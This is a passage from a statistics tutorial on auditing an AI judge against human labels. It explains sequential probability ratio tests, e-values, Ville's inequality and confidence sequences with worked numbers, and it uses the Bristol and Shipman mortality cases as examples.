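| 10% | 26% | 166 |
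| 11% | 46% | 174 |
| 12% | 66% | 165 |
| 15% | 95% | 98 |
| 20% | 99.8% | 47 |

The SPRT needs the fewest labels when the judge is clearly sound or clearly unsound, and the most when it is in between. Even then it needs fewer labels on average than the fixed test's 218, but a single audit can run far longer. For a judge near 11%, about three in ten audits need more than 218 labels, and nearly one in ten need more than 400, which is four weeks of labelling.

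The test is also almost equally likely to call such a judge sound or unsound, so two teams auditing it would disagree about half the time. Moving the two rates closer together shrinks this middle zone but makes every audit longer.

Since at least the 1960s, statisticians have worked on shortening the long audits that occur when the judge's true rate lies between 8% and 15%. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* lists Lorden's 1976 paper on the "2-SPRT", which runs two tests side by side. In the example, one test compares 11% with 8% and the other 11% with 15%. The auditor declares the judge unsound if the first test's ratio reaches 20, and sound if the second's does. The two stopping lines slope towards each other and meet, so the audit cannot last beyond 487 labels. In exchange, it takes somewhat longer when the true rate is 8% or 15%.

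### Stopping at a maximum number of labels

A simpler way to avoid an endless audit is to cap it, say at 200 labels or ten days. At 200 labels, the SPRT passes the judge if there are 18 or fewer disagreements and fails it if there are 27 or more. With 19 to 26, the operator has to decide what to report.

Reporting "undecided" when an audit reaches its cap can't make either error more probable, because the cap only removes chances to cross a threshold. However, roughly one in six audits will end undecided for a judge at 8%, one in ten at 15%, and one in three around 11%.

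Forcing a conclusion from the sign of S is riskier. S is negative at 22 disagreements and positive at 23, so the judge would now pass with 19 to 22 disagreements. When the true rate is 15%, the probability of a count in that range is about 5.6%. Forcing a conclusion could therefore nearly double the probability of false reassurance, although the actual increase is smaller because some of those audits would already have ended.

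### Rates that change and scores with grades

The SPRT assumes that the disagreement rate is constant while the audit runs. Suppose the first 60 labels contain only three disagreements. The score is then −2.63, and five more agreements will pass the judge. If the disagreement rate then jumps to 20%, there is still a 33% chance that the next five labels all agree and the judge passes. If it doesn't pass then, the score takes about 89 labels at the 20% rate to reach the alarm threshold, compared with 47 for an audit that starts from zero.

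A pass covers only the labels in that audit. An operator who starts a new SPRT whenever one ends will get a false alarm from a judge at 8% about once every 20 audits, or every 2,400 labels. The CUSUM, a relative of the SPRT built to detect changes, never lets the score fall below zero, so a good record can't accumulate.

Graded verdicts cause a different difficulty because the average gap between two grades doesn't determine how often each size of gap occurs, whereas the disagreement rate for a yes-or-no label fixes the whole distribution. On a five-point scale, an average gap of 0.08 of the full scale could mean that 8% of items differ by the full scale, or that 32% differ by one point. To compute a likelihood ratio, the auditor must specify how often each size of gap occurs under both hypotheses, and if that guess is wrong, the test's error limits are no longer guaranteed. Counting every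 gap above some size as a disagreement restores the simple test but loses the distinction between small and large gaps.

### When the bad rate is unknown

The operator may know that 8% is acceptable without knowing how bad a failing judge would be. An SPRT designed for 15% will still catch a judge at 30%, but more slowly than one designed for 30%. Three variants of the test don't require choosing a single alternative.

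The mixture version computes a likelihood ratio for each of several possible bad rates and averages the ratios with weights fixed in advance. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) compare this to a gambler spreading a stake over several bets against the null hypothesis instead of putting it all on one. They find the idea in work by Ville (1939), Wald (1947) and Robbins (1970).

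In the audit worked by hand, suppose the mixture puts equal weights on rates of 12%, 15% and 30%. At label 21, with six disagreements, the three ratios are 5.8, 13.3 and 46.1. Their average is 21.7, so the mixture crosses the threshold of 20 three labels before the ordinary SPRT, mostly because of the 30% component. If the true rate were 15%, spreading the weights would slow the test. The average is always at least a third of the 15% ratio, so in the worst case that ratio must reach 60 instead of 20, which takes about 40 more labels. The threshold of 20 remains valid because each ratio, and so their average, is an e-value, meaning its expected value is at most one when the judge is acceptable.

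The plug-in version estimates the bad rate from earlier labels and uses that estimate to score the next one. Fischer and Ramdas use a smoothed average that never goes below the acceptable rate. In the example, the estimate stays at 8% through label 3, then rises to (0.08 + 1)/4 = 27% for label 4. The error guarantee still holds because the auditor fixes each estimate before seeing the label it is used to score. In Fischer and Ramdas's simulations, this version needed more observations than a test given the alternative in advance.

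The maximised SPRT, which Kulldorff and colleagues proposed in 2011 for monitoring the safety of drugs and vaccines, always uses the rate that best fits the data so far, including the label being scored. This makes the statistic too large. If the first label is a disagreement, the best-fitting rate is 100% and the ratio is 1/0.08 = 12.5. If it is an agreement, the ratio stays at 1. For a judge at 8%, the expected value after one label is therefore 0.08 × 12.5 + 0.92 × 1 = 1.92, nearly double the limit of 1 for an e-value. A threshold of 20 no longer guarantees a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, and the auditor has to compute a higher threshold for a stated maximum number of labels. The mixture is easier to defend in an audit with no end date.

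### Bristol and Shipman

The SPRT has been tested on medical records where investigators later established what had gone wrong. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied it to three sets of past deaths. The first covered infants under one who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. The second covered Harold Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. Shipman was an English family doctor, and a public inquiry later confirmed that he had murdered 215 people. The third set came from a team of heart surgeons in London.

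"Risk-adjusted" means that the score allows for how ill each patient was. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the formula for a similar chart, which tests whether the odds of death are R times the expected odds. If a patient's expected probability of death is p, a death adds log(R/(1 − p + Rp)) to the score and a survival adds log(1/(1 − p + Rp)). With R = 2, a death adds 0.64 if the patient's risk was 5%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. An auditor could score a judge's mistakes in the same way, so that a disagreement on an easy item counts for more than one on a hard item.

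With boundaries that Spiegelhalter and colleagues call reasonable, the test could have raised an alarm at Bristol after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. For Shipman it could have done so in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and whom they compared him with. The London surgeons showed no significant deviation from expected performance.

The two Shipman dates are twelve years apart because they rest on different baselines and records, which shows how much the choice of acceptable rate matters. No choice of thresholds would have made up for a poor comparison. With the more favourable data, in 1985 a test for a doubling of deaths at home or in his practice among women aged 65 and over crossed even the threshold for error rates of one in a million.

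The analysis was also retrospective. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) stress in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that Shipman was detectable only in theory, because nobody had data on death rates by family doctor at the time. England and Wales had more than 27,000 family doctors, so a 1% false-alarm probability for each would flag about 270 whose patients were dying at the expected rate.

A feasibility study for the inquiry monitored 1,009 doctors from 1993 to 1999 with a CUSUM chart, and 12 of them, including Shipman, set off the alarm. The other 11 had many patients dying in care homes, which probably explained their figures. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend such charts for screening, with a careful investigation after each alarm.

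Results from hospitals are closer to what an operator might expect from routine use. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* ran a risk-adjusted SPRT on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts, with error limits of 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed problems. Over 83 hospital-years, the test flagged six cases of high mortality at three hospitals, while the state's public reports listed five at two hospitals.

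## How do e-values keep a test valid however often it is checked?

Wald's test assumes that the disagreement rate stays constant and requires the exact probability of every possible verdict under both hypotheses. E-values need neither, and they still let the auditor check after every label. They treat the audit as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, the bets make no profit on average, so a large profit is evidence against the null.

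### Betting against an acceptable judge

The alarm test has the null hypothesis that the disagreement rate p is at most 8%. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and chooses a number λ ≥ 0 before each label. The label then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(D − 0.08),

where D is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. With λ = 1, a disagreement multiplies the wealth by 1.92 and an agreement by 0.92. If the rate is exactly 8%, the expected factor is 0.08 × 1.92 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 1, so the bet is fair. For any other rate it is 1 + λ(p − 0.08). A judge at 5% gives 0.97, and the gambler loses on average.

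Each factor is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. The wealth is the product of the factors so far. Under the null, the wealth is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value after the next label is at most its current value. Any nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process, a running statistic that is an e-value at every stopping time.

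Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, warn that a series of e-values need not be an e-process. For example, suppose an auditor recomputes an ordinary 95% interval every day, and a statistic equals 20 on days when the judge passes under that interval and 0 on other days. A judge at the 15% limit passes on any one day with probability at most 5%, so the statistic's expected value that day is at most 1. But this judge passes at least once in ten days with probability 14.5%. If the auditor stops at the first pass, the statistic's expected value is 20 × 0.145 = 2.9, which is above 1.

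The betting argument requires only that, given the labels so far, the next one has at most an 8% chance of disagreeing with the judge. The labels don't have to be independent, and the disagreement rate can change over time within that limit.

### Ville's inequality

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that if the null is true, wealth that starts at 1 ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. For α = 5% the threshold is 20. The proof is short:

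1. Pick any number of labels n. The gambler stops betting when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or after label n if it hasn't. Stopping is the same as choosing λ = 0 from then on, which the rules allow, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1.
2. The final wealth is at least 1/α if it reached the threshold, and otherwise at least 0. Its expected value is therefore at least (1/α) × P(threshold reached by label n).
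3. Together, these give P(threshold reached by label n) ≤ α. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching the threshold is also at most α.

Checking more often can't push the false-alarm rate above its limit, because the proof covers even someone who checks after every label and stops at the most favorable moment. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates this with a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half.

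The reassurance test reverses the bet. Its null is p ≥ 15%, and each label multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(0.15 − D).

In the reassurance test, agreements increase the auditor's wealth. The expected factor by which wealth changes is 1 + λ(0.15 − p), where p is the judge's disagreement rate. This factor is at most 1 for every judge at or above the 0.15 limit. The auditor tracks wealth separately for each test and declares the judge unsound if the alarm wealth reaches 20, or sound if the reassurance wealth does.

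### Why λ must be predictable and capped

The auditor must fix λ before seeing the label. Suppose an auditor instead uses λ = 0.951 for disagreements and 0 for agreements. The wealth then grows by a factor of 1.875 at each disagreement and never falls. It passes 20 at the fifth disagreement, which takes 62.5 labels on average even for a judge that disagrees with the human labels 8% of the time.

λ may depend on earlier labels, but basing it on the current item can also break the guarantee. Suppose half the items are hard, with a disagreement rate of 14%, and half are easy, with a rate of 2%. The average is 8%, so the judge is acceptable. An auditor who bets 0.951 on hard items and nothing on easy ones has an expected factor of 1.057 per hard item, and the wealth tends to grow even though the null is true. Such bets are valid only if the 8% limit applies to hard items separately.

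The cap on λ keeps the wealth from becoming negative, as the second step of the proof requires. A gambler who could go into debt could double the stake after each loss and eventually reach any target. In the alarm test, an agreement multiplies the wealth by 1 − 0.08λ, so λ can be at most 12.5. In the reassurance test, a disagreement multiplies it by 1 − 0.85λ, so the maximum is about 1.18.

Betting the maximum is valid but unwise, because at λ = 12.5 a single agreement reduces the wealth to zero, and no later run of disagreements can restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on methods that avoid it. An auditor who caps λ at half the maximum never loses more than half the current wealth on any one label.

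### The likelihood ratio as a bet

The SPRT's likelihood ratio is one of these bets. In the alarm test, setting λ = 0.07/(0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.951 gives factors of 1.875 for a disagreement and 0.924 for an agreement, which are the likelihood ratios for 15% against 8%. In the reassurance test, setting λ = 0.07/(0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.549 gives 0.533 for a disagreement and 1.082 for an agreement, which are the likelihood ratios for 8% against 15%.

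Here is how both kinds of wealth change over six labels:

| Label | Verdicts | Alarm wealth | Reassurance wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agree | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 2 | agree | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| 3 | disagree | 1.60 | 0.62 |
| 4 | agree | 1.48 | 0.68 |
| 5 | disagree | 2.77 | 0.36 |
| 6 | agree | 2.56 | 0.39 |

With these two values of λ, each wealth is the reciprocal of the other. Running both tests until either wealth reaches 20 is therefore the same as running the SPRT with the conservative thresholds of 20 and 1/20.

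The alarm test needs an average of about 111 labels when the true rate is 15%, and the reassurance test needs about 133 when it is 8%. These estimates come from dividing 3.00, the logarithm of 20, by the average change in the SPRT's score per label. Overshoot can raise the averages to at most 134 and 137. The estimates are a little above the SPRT's averages of 98 and 118, partly because the SPRT also ends some audits early with the wrong conclusion. The number of labels varies between audits, with a standard deviation of nearly 100 in both tests.

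### Choosing the bet when the true rate is unknown

Every λ in the alarm test corresponds to a guess about the bad judge's rate, q = 0.08 + 0.0736λ. The table gives the average number of labels needed to reach a wealth of 20 for several guesses, ignoring overshoot:

| Rate the bet assumes | λ | Labels if the true rate is 15% | Labels if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 203 | 58 |
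| 12% | 0.54 | 130 | 33 |
| 15% | 0.95 | 111 | 22 |
| 20% | 1.63 | 161 | 17 |
| 30% | 2.99 | wealth tends to shrink | 15 |

A small bet is slow to detect a bad judge, but one that is too large can lose money even when the judge is bad. The bet for 15% loses on average against any judge below about 11.2%, so it will probably never detect a judge at 10%.

Wealth grows fastest in the long run when the gambler maximises its expected *logarithm*, because each bet multiplies the wealth and so adds to its logarithm. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) credits this rule, known as the Kelly criterion, to a 1956 technical report by J. L. Kelly. Maximising expected wealth instead would be a mistake. Against a judge at 15%, the expected factor is 1 + 0.07λ, which is largest at λ = 12.5, where the gambler has an 85% chance of losing everything on the first label.

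For a yes-or-no label, the Kelly bet sets q equal to the true rate. An auditor who knew that rate would need about 42 labels to detect a judge with a rate of 20%, and about 1,180 labels, or 59 days, to detect one with a rate of 10%. In practice, the auditor has to learn the rate as the labels arrive.

The plug-in method sets the bet λ using the disagreement rate estimated from earlier labels. Ramdas and colleagues warn against using the raw observed rate. If the first label is a disagreement, that rate is 100%, so λ is 12.5 and the next agreement reduces the e-value to zero. Smoothing the estimate, as Fischer and Ramdas do, avoids this.

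In the mixture method each bet grows separately, so the money shifts towards the bets that have done well. In the earlier example with bets on 12%, 15% and 30%, most of the money was in the 30% bet by label 21, so the combined bet on the next label assumed a rate of about 25%.

In an alarm test, the auditor should bet only on disagreement rates above 8%. If the auditor spreads the bets evenly from 0% to 100%, a judge that agrees with people 100 times in a row brings the wealth to 41. The wealth grows because the labels are strong evidence against a rate of 8%, but they point to a lower rate, which is no reason to raise an alarm.

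Low wealth in one test isn't evidence for its null hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues note that a gambler who never bets keeps a wealth of 1 whatever the truth is. Suppose 15 of 100 labels are disagreements and the alarm bet assumes 30%. The alarm wealth falls to 0.03, but the reassurance wealth is also low, at 0.07. The alarm bet lost because it assumed too high a disagreement rate, and neither test provides evidence that the judge is sound.

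### Graded verdicts

The betting factor 1 + λ(D − 0.08) also works for graded verdicts, where D can be any number from 0 to 1. Its expected value depends only on the average of D, so the error guarantee holds for every distribution whose average is at most 0.08. Chugg and colleagues describe the general construction for means of bounded data.

The distribution of gaps still affects how many labels the test needs. Suppose the average gap is 0.15 of the range of a five-point scale. If 15% of items differ by the full range and the rest match, the bet with λ = 0.951 takes about 111 labels to reach 20. If 60% of items differ by one point and the rest match, it takes about 51. The best λ for this second case is 5.1, and with it the bet would take about 18. An auditor doesn't have to know which case applies, because a method that adjusts λ from past labels can approach the better bet.

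*CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, uses such bets on losses rescaled from 0 to 1. It splits the stake between a bet that the average loss is above a candidate value and a bet that it is below. Repeating the test for every candidate value gives an interval for the average loss.

### Combining e-values

Suppose the first 100 labels contain 12 disagreements. The ordinary test gives a p-value of about 10%, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. The operator finds this worrying but inconclusive and pays for another 100 labels. The usual methods for combining p-values assume that the second batch would have been collected whatever the first one showed, but here the operator collected it because of the first result. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this problem with a clinical trial that has the same p-value.

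The auditor can multiply the e-values from successive batches. With the 15% bet, 12 disagreements in 100 labels give an e-value of 1.8. If the next 100 labels contain 15 disagreements, their e-value is 14.9, and the product is 26.6, enough for an alarm. The auditor can use the first result to decide whether to continue and to choose λ for the second batch, but has to include every batch in the product. Leaving out a week with an e-value of 0.3 would make the product more than three times too large.

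E-values can be multiplied only if each is valid given the results before it, so e-values from two tests on the same labels can't be multiplied. If the auditor squares the alarm wealth, which counts the same evidence twice, the expected factor for a judge at 8% becomes 1.067 per label. After 100 labels, the expected value of the squared wealth is over 600.

The auditor can instead average dependent e-values, using weights fixed in advance. If two definitions of disagreement give e-values of 30 and 2 on the same labels, the equally weighted average is 16, which isn't enough to reject the claim that both nulls are true. Chugg and colleagues cite a proof that weighted averages, which may include the constant 1 as a term, are the only merging rules that no other rule improves on when the e-values can depend on each other in any way.

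Averaging also helps detect a decline confined to one category of work. If disagreement rises from 8% to 40% on a tenth of the items, as in the earlier example, the wealth from a single bet on a 15% rate in the pooled labels barely grows. If the auditor instead keeps separate wealth for ten equal categories and raises the alarm when the average reaches 20, one category reaching 200 is enough. That takes about 26 labels from the failing category. It receives two of the day's 20 labels on average, so the alarm comes after about 13 days.

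### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Suppose the judge and the human labels agree on 19 items and disagree on the 20th. One auditor planned to collect exactly 20 labels, and another planned to stop at the first disagreement. For the null hypothesis that the disagreement rate p is 15%, the first auditor's p-value is 17.6% and the second's is 4.6%, even though their labels are identical.

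Bayesians find this absurd. They update a prior probability for each hypothesis using the likelihood, which is the same function of p under both plans, so the posterior is the same too. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage argued on these grounds that the reason for stopping is irrelevant. The reassurance wealth with λ = 0.549 does not depend on the reason either, and is 2.4 for both auditors.

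A posterior also has a guarantee under repeated looks, but it differs from Ville's. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. He ran 40,000 experiments, half under each hypothesis, and stopped each when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the two hypotheses had been true in about that proportion, so the odds remained accurate.

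This works if the cases occur as often as the prior assumes. When de Heide and Grünwald fixed the effect size instead of drawing it from the prior, the posterior odds overstated the evidence considerably more with early stopping than with a fixed sample. They conclude that only people who truly believe their priors can ignore the stopping rule, and most users rely on default priors that they wouldn't bet on.

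Suppose the auditor of a model judge gives 8% and 15% equal prior probability and raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 20, which corresponds to a posterior probability of at least 95% that the judge is bad. Now suppose only 100 of 10,000 judges are bad. If no audit stops before an alarm, nearly all the bad judges eventually set one off, but so do between 264 and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 17% to 27% of the alarms are then correct, not 95%. Ville's inequality still holds, since at most 5% of the good judges set off an alarm, but it doesn't determine the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how common bad judges are.

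A posterior can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose an auditor treats every disagreement rate as equally likely at the start and passes the judge when the posterior probability that its rate is below 15% reaches 95%. This rule passes the judge at every count where the ordinary one-sided interval would. If the auditor checks daily for ten days, the rule therefore passes a judge whose true rate is exactly 15% at least 14.5% of the time. This is consistent with the Bayesian guarantee, which is an average over judges of all rates, few of which are close to 15%.

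A Bayes factor is an e-value when the null is a single rate. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other, each averaged over a prior. If the null is a rate of exactly 8%, computing the Bayes factor is the same as using the mixture method with the prior as the stakes, so Ville's inequality applies.

Bayes factors and e-values usually differ when the null covers many disagreement rates. Suppose the prior spreads the null evenly over 0–8% and the alternative evenly over 8–100%. After one label, the Bayes factor is 13.5 for a disagreement and 0.48 for an agreement. If the true rate is 8%, its expected value is 1.52, so it isn't an e-value, whose expected value can't exceed 1 under the null. Using 8% as the null and only higher rates as the alternative keeps the expected value at or below 1 for every acceptable judge.

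### How much power do e-values lose?

The main practical objection to e-values is that, at a fixed sample size, they require stronger evidence than p-values. With exactly 100 labels, the ordinary alarm test requires 14 disagreements and detects a judge with a 15% disagreement rate in 65% of audits. The e-value for the 15% bet requires 16 disagreements and detects the same judge in 43% of audits.

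Much of this gap comes from looking only once, which wastes the main advantage of an e-process. If the auditor checks after every label, the wealth reaches 20 within 100 labels in 56% of audits. An audit that hasn't reached 20 by then can continue without a new error allowance. A fixed test that detects 95% of such judges needs about 218 labels every time, whereas the e-process needs at most 134 on average. The fixed test is still better for an operator who will certainly stop at 100 labels and look only then.

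The auditor can also recover part of the loss when the audit has a known maximum length. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives an exact equation for the probability of crossing a threshold by a chosen horizon, and shows how to use a threshold below 1/α. In the running example, a judge at 8% has only a 1.5% to 2.8% chance of setting off the alarm within 100 labels, so the threshold of 20 is stricter than a 100-label audit requires. With a lower threshold, the auditor may still stop early, but continuing past the horizon could break the error guarantee.

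Converting an ordinary p-value into an e-value is a poor shortcut. One valid conversion is 0.5/√p, where p is now the p-value. It turns the p-value of 2.8% for 14 disagreements in 100 into an e-value of 3.0, while the 15% bet gives 7.35 for the same labels. A converted e-value of 20 would require a p-value of about 0.06%.

Chugg and colleagues accept a further objection, that different bets give different e-values for the same data. An auditor who ran both a mixture and the bet for 15% and reported whichever reached 20 first would lose the 5% guarantee, so the auditor has to write down the betting rule before the first label arrives.

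## How does a confidence sequence report the disagreement rate at every moment?

An e-process tests one claim, such as a disagreement rate of 15%. An operator usually wants to know the rate itself and how precise the estimate is. A confidence sequence gives an interval for the rate after every label, and one error guarantee covers all the intervals together.

### Coverage at all times together

Let Cₙ be the interval after n labels and p the true disagreement rate. Ordinary 95% intervals satisfy

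for every n: P(p is in Cₙ) ≥ 95%.

A 95% confidence sequence satisfies

P(for every n, p is in Cₙ) ≥ 95%.

In the second statement, "for every n" is inside the probability. If 1,000 auditors each follow a stable judge indefinitely using ordinary intervals, all of them will eventually see an interval that misses the true rate. If they use 95% confidence sequences instead, on average at least 950 of them will never see an interval that misses it.

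The guarantee therefore holds at any stopping time. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that it also holds at times chosen with hindsight. If a manager looks back over a quarter and quotes the interval from the day that makes the judge look best, that interval still has at most a 5% chance of missing the true rate.

Howard and colleagues trace confidence sequences to a 1967 paper by Darling and Robbins, *Confidence Sequences for Mean, Variance, and Median*. According to Ramdas and colleagues, they remained a niche topic in statistics until about 2017.

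### Testing every candidate rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe a general construction:

1. For every candidate rate m between 0 and 100%, start an e-process whose null hypothesis is that the true rate is m.
2. Update all of them after each label.
3. Report the candidates whose wealth is still below 20.

This involves infinitely many tests but needs no correction for multiple testing. Only one candidate is the true rate, and rejecting any other is correct, so the sequence fails only if the true rate is rejected. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most 5%.

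For yes-or-no labels, a simple choice is the mixture method with the stake spread evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. After k disagreements in n labels, the wealth against candidate m is

1 / [(n + 1) × P(k disagreements in n labels if the rate is m)].

The auditor keeps m as long as the binomial probability in this formula is above 0.05/(n + 1). Howard and colleagues credit Ville with this type of mixture.

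An even spread was a poor choice for the alarm test, but it works fine in a confidence sequence. After 100 straight agreements, the interval for the judge's disagreement rate runs from 0 to 7.3%, which shows that the rate is below 8%.

Here is how the interval might develop in the running example:

| Day | Labels | Disagreements | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 1.4% to 47.1% |
| 5 | 100 | 9 | 2.4% to 21.5% |
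| 10 | 200 | 17 | 3.3% to 17.0% |
| 15 | 300 | 24 | 3.6% to 14.7% |

### Reading the display

The operator compares the two ends of the interval with the two rates set beforehand. If the upper end is below 15%, the judge is sound. If the lower end is above 8%, the alarm goes off. Otherwise, labelling continues. The judge in the table passes on day 15.

A judge whose true disagreement rate is 15% or higher can pass only if the interval misses that rate, so the probability of wrongly passing it is at most 5% over the whole audit. By the same argument, the probability of a false alarm is also at most 5%. A two-sided 95% sequence is slightly stricter than the operator needs, because only one of these errors is possible for any given judge. A lower and an upper sequence with 5% error each would be enough.

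Both conditions can hold at once. If the observed rate stays at 11%, the upper end of the interval falls below 15% after about 980 labels, and the lower end rises above 8% after about 1,230.

A confidence sequence needs more labels than a test designed for one question. If the observed rate stays at 8%, the interval falls below 15% after about 275 labels, while the reassurance bet tuned to 8% against 15% needs 133 on average. If the observed rate stays at 15%, the alarm takes about 215 labels, compared with 111 for the tuned bet.

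The confidence sequence needs extra labels, but it lets the operator change the limit during the audit without weakening the guarantee, because its coverage of the true rate doesn't depend on the limit. On day 10 in the table, for example, the labels already support the claim that the rate is below 20%. An SPRT set up for 8% and 15% would not test that claim.

### A formula for the interval

Finding the ends of the even-mixture interval requires a small numerical search. Howard and colleagues also give a version with a closed formula, which works for graded verdicts too. In the notation used here, the derivation is as follows:

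1. Hoeffding proved in 1963 that if D lies between 0 and 1 and has mean m, then exp(λ(D − m) − λ²/8) has an expected value of at most 1 for every λ. It is therefore an e-value.
2. Multiplying over n labels gives exp(λS − nλ²/8), where S is the sum of the differences D − m.
3. Averaging this over a normal distribution of λ, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2ρ, gives exp(2ρ²S²/(nρ² + 1)) / √(nρ² + 1).
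4. The auditor keeps m while this is below 1/α. Solving for S/n gives the margin on either side of the observed average:

0.5 × √[ 2(nρ² + 1)/(n²ρ²) × ln(√(nρ² + 1)/α) ].

Averaging over λ is essential because the margin from a single fixed λ cannot shrink to zero. If λ is chosen to be best at 100 labels, the margin there is 13.6 percentage points, the same as for Hoeffding's ordinary fixed-sample interval, but it never falls below 6.8 points however many more labels arrive. The normal mixture has a wider margin at 100 labels, but its margin keeps shrinking towards zero.

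The auditor has to choose ρ before the first label. For a 95% sequence, the margin is tightest relative to an ordinary interval at about 8.2/ρ² labels. With ρ = 0.1, that is around 820 labels, or 41 days in the running example. Choosing ρ = 0.29 instead moves that point to around 100 labels. This narrows the margin at 100 labels from 18.3 points to 15.2, but widens the margin at 10,000 labels from 1.6 points to 1.8.

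A rough guess of the sample size is good enough for tuning the sequence. Howard and colleagues calculate that the margin is about 3.0 standard errors at the sample size it was tuned for and 3.6 at a hundred times that size. They advise guessing low, because the margin, measured in standard errors, grows slowly beyond the tuned size. They also describe sequences that eventually shrink faster, at the fastest rate the law of the iterated logarithm allows. But in their comparison the normal mixture is tighter over about a thousandfold range of sample sizes, which is wider than most audits will span.

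### Why ordinary intervals are narrower at 8%

The factor 0.5 in the formula is the largest standard deviation that a value between 0 and 1 can have. A yes-or-no record of disagreement reaches it only when the judge and the human labels disagree half the time. At a disagreement rate of 8%, the standard deviation is √(0.08 × 0.92) = 0.27, so the formula allows for almost twice the actual variation.

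The table gives margins in percentage points for an observed rate of 8%. The empirical-Bernstein figures are approximate. The even-mixture interval is not symmetric, so its figures are half the interval's width.

| Labels | Ordinary interval | Fixed-sample Hoeffding | Normal mixture, ρ = 0.1 | Empirical Bernstein | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 13.6 | 18.3 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
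| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Only the intervals in the last three columns remain valid under repeated looks. At 1,000 labels, the normal mixture's margin is 3.1 points wider than the ordinary one. About 2.2 of those points come from overstating the variation, since the margin would be 2.6 points if the formula used 0.27 instead of 0.5 for the variation. The empirical-Bernstein and even-mixture sequences remove about three quarters of that 2.2-point excess. The remaining difference from the ordinary interval comes mostly from allowing unlimited looks.

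An empirical-Bernstein sequence measures the variation from the labels themselves. In Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's version, the auditor predicts each D with a smoothed average μ̂ of the earlier ones and chooses a bet λ between 0 and 1 from earlier data. The centre of the interval is the average of D weighted by λ, and the margin is

[ ln(2/α) + Σ (D − μ̂)² × (−ln(1 − λ) − λ) ] / Σ λ.

If μ̂ is 8%, an agreement has a squared error of 0.0064 and adds almost nothing to the margin. A disagreement adds 0.85 times the factor for λ, but there are few disagreements. Better predictions narrow the interval, which remains valid even when the predictions are poor.

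The constants in a confidence sequence's formula affect its width noticeably at the sample sizes of an audit. Howard and colleagues give an explicit empirical-Bernstein formula that is easy to compute, but at an 8% disagreement rate its margin is about 26 percentage points after 100 labels and 5.2 after 1,000, wider than the plain normal mixture's at both sizes. By 10,000 labels its margin is 1.3 points, narrower than the normal mixture's.

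Replacing 0.5 with the observed standard deviation breaks the guarantee, though it is easier. Howard and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated streams, each with 100,000 yes-or-no observations and a true rate of 1%. The intervals were too narrow and missed the true rate more often than allowed. The empirical-Bernstein intervals were only slightly wider in long streams and kept the error rate within the allowed limit.

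For data between 0 and 1, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prefer the split bet that *CELEUS* also uses, which places part of the stake on each side of every candidate rate. In their simulations, the resulting confidence sequence was as narrow as the others on fair coin flips, which have the greatest possible variance, and clearly narrower on lopsided data with little variance. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use the same approach to estimate a model's accuracy on a benchmark and stop when the interval is narrow enough. Its main inconvenience, they note, is that the width usually has no explicit formula, so it is hard to work out in advance how many labels an audit will need.

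Measuring the variation helps most with graded verdicts. If 32% of items differ by one point on a five-point scale and the rest match, the average gap is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.12. After 1,000 labels, the empirical-Bernstein margin is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the normal mixture.

### Running intersections

If the true disagreement rate is constant and every interval so far contains it, their overlap does too. This overlap, called the running intersection, has the same 95% guarantee and never widens, so some dashboards show it instead of the latest interval.

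The upper end of the running intersection is the lowest upper end so far, so it first falls below 15% on the same day as the latest interval's upper end. Using the intersection therefore doesn't make any decision earlier. The day after a pass, the latest interval's upper end may drift back above 15%, while the intersection's stays below it. For a stable judge, both intervals are valid, and the pass stands.

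However, the running intersection can be badly misleading when the judge changes. Suppose the judge from the table passes on day 15 with an interval of 3.6% to 14.7%, and its disagreement rate then jumps to 20%. After another 300 labels with 60 disagreements, the latest interval is 9.5% to 19.5%, but the running intersection is 9.5% to 14.7%. The intersection looks more precise, but its upper limit is still below 15% when the current rate is 20% and the average over the whole audit is 14%.

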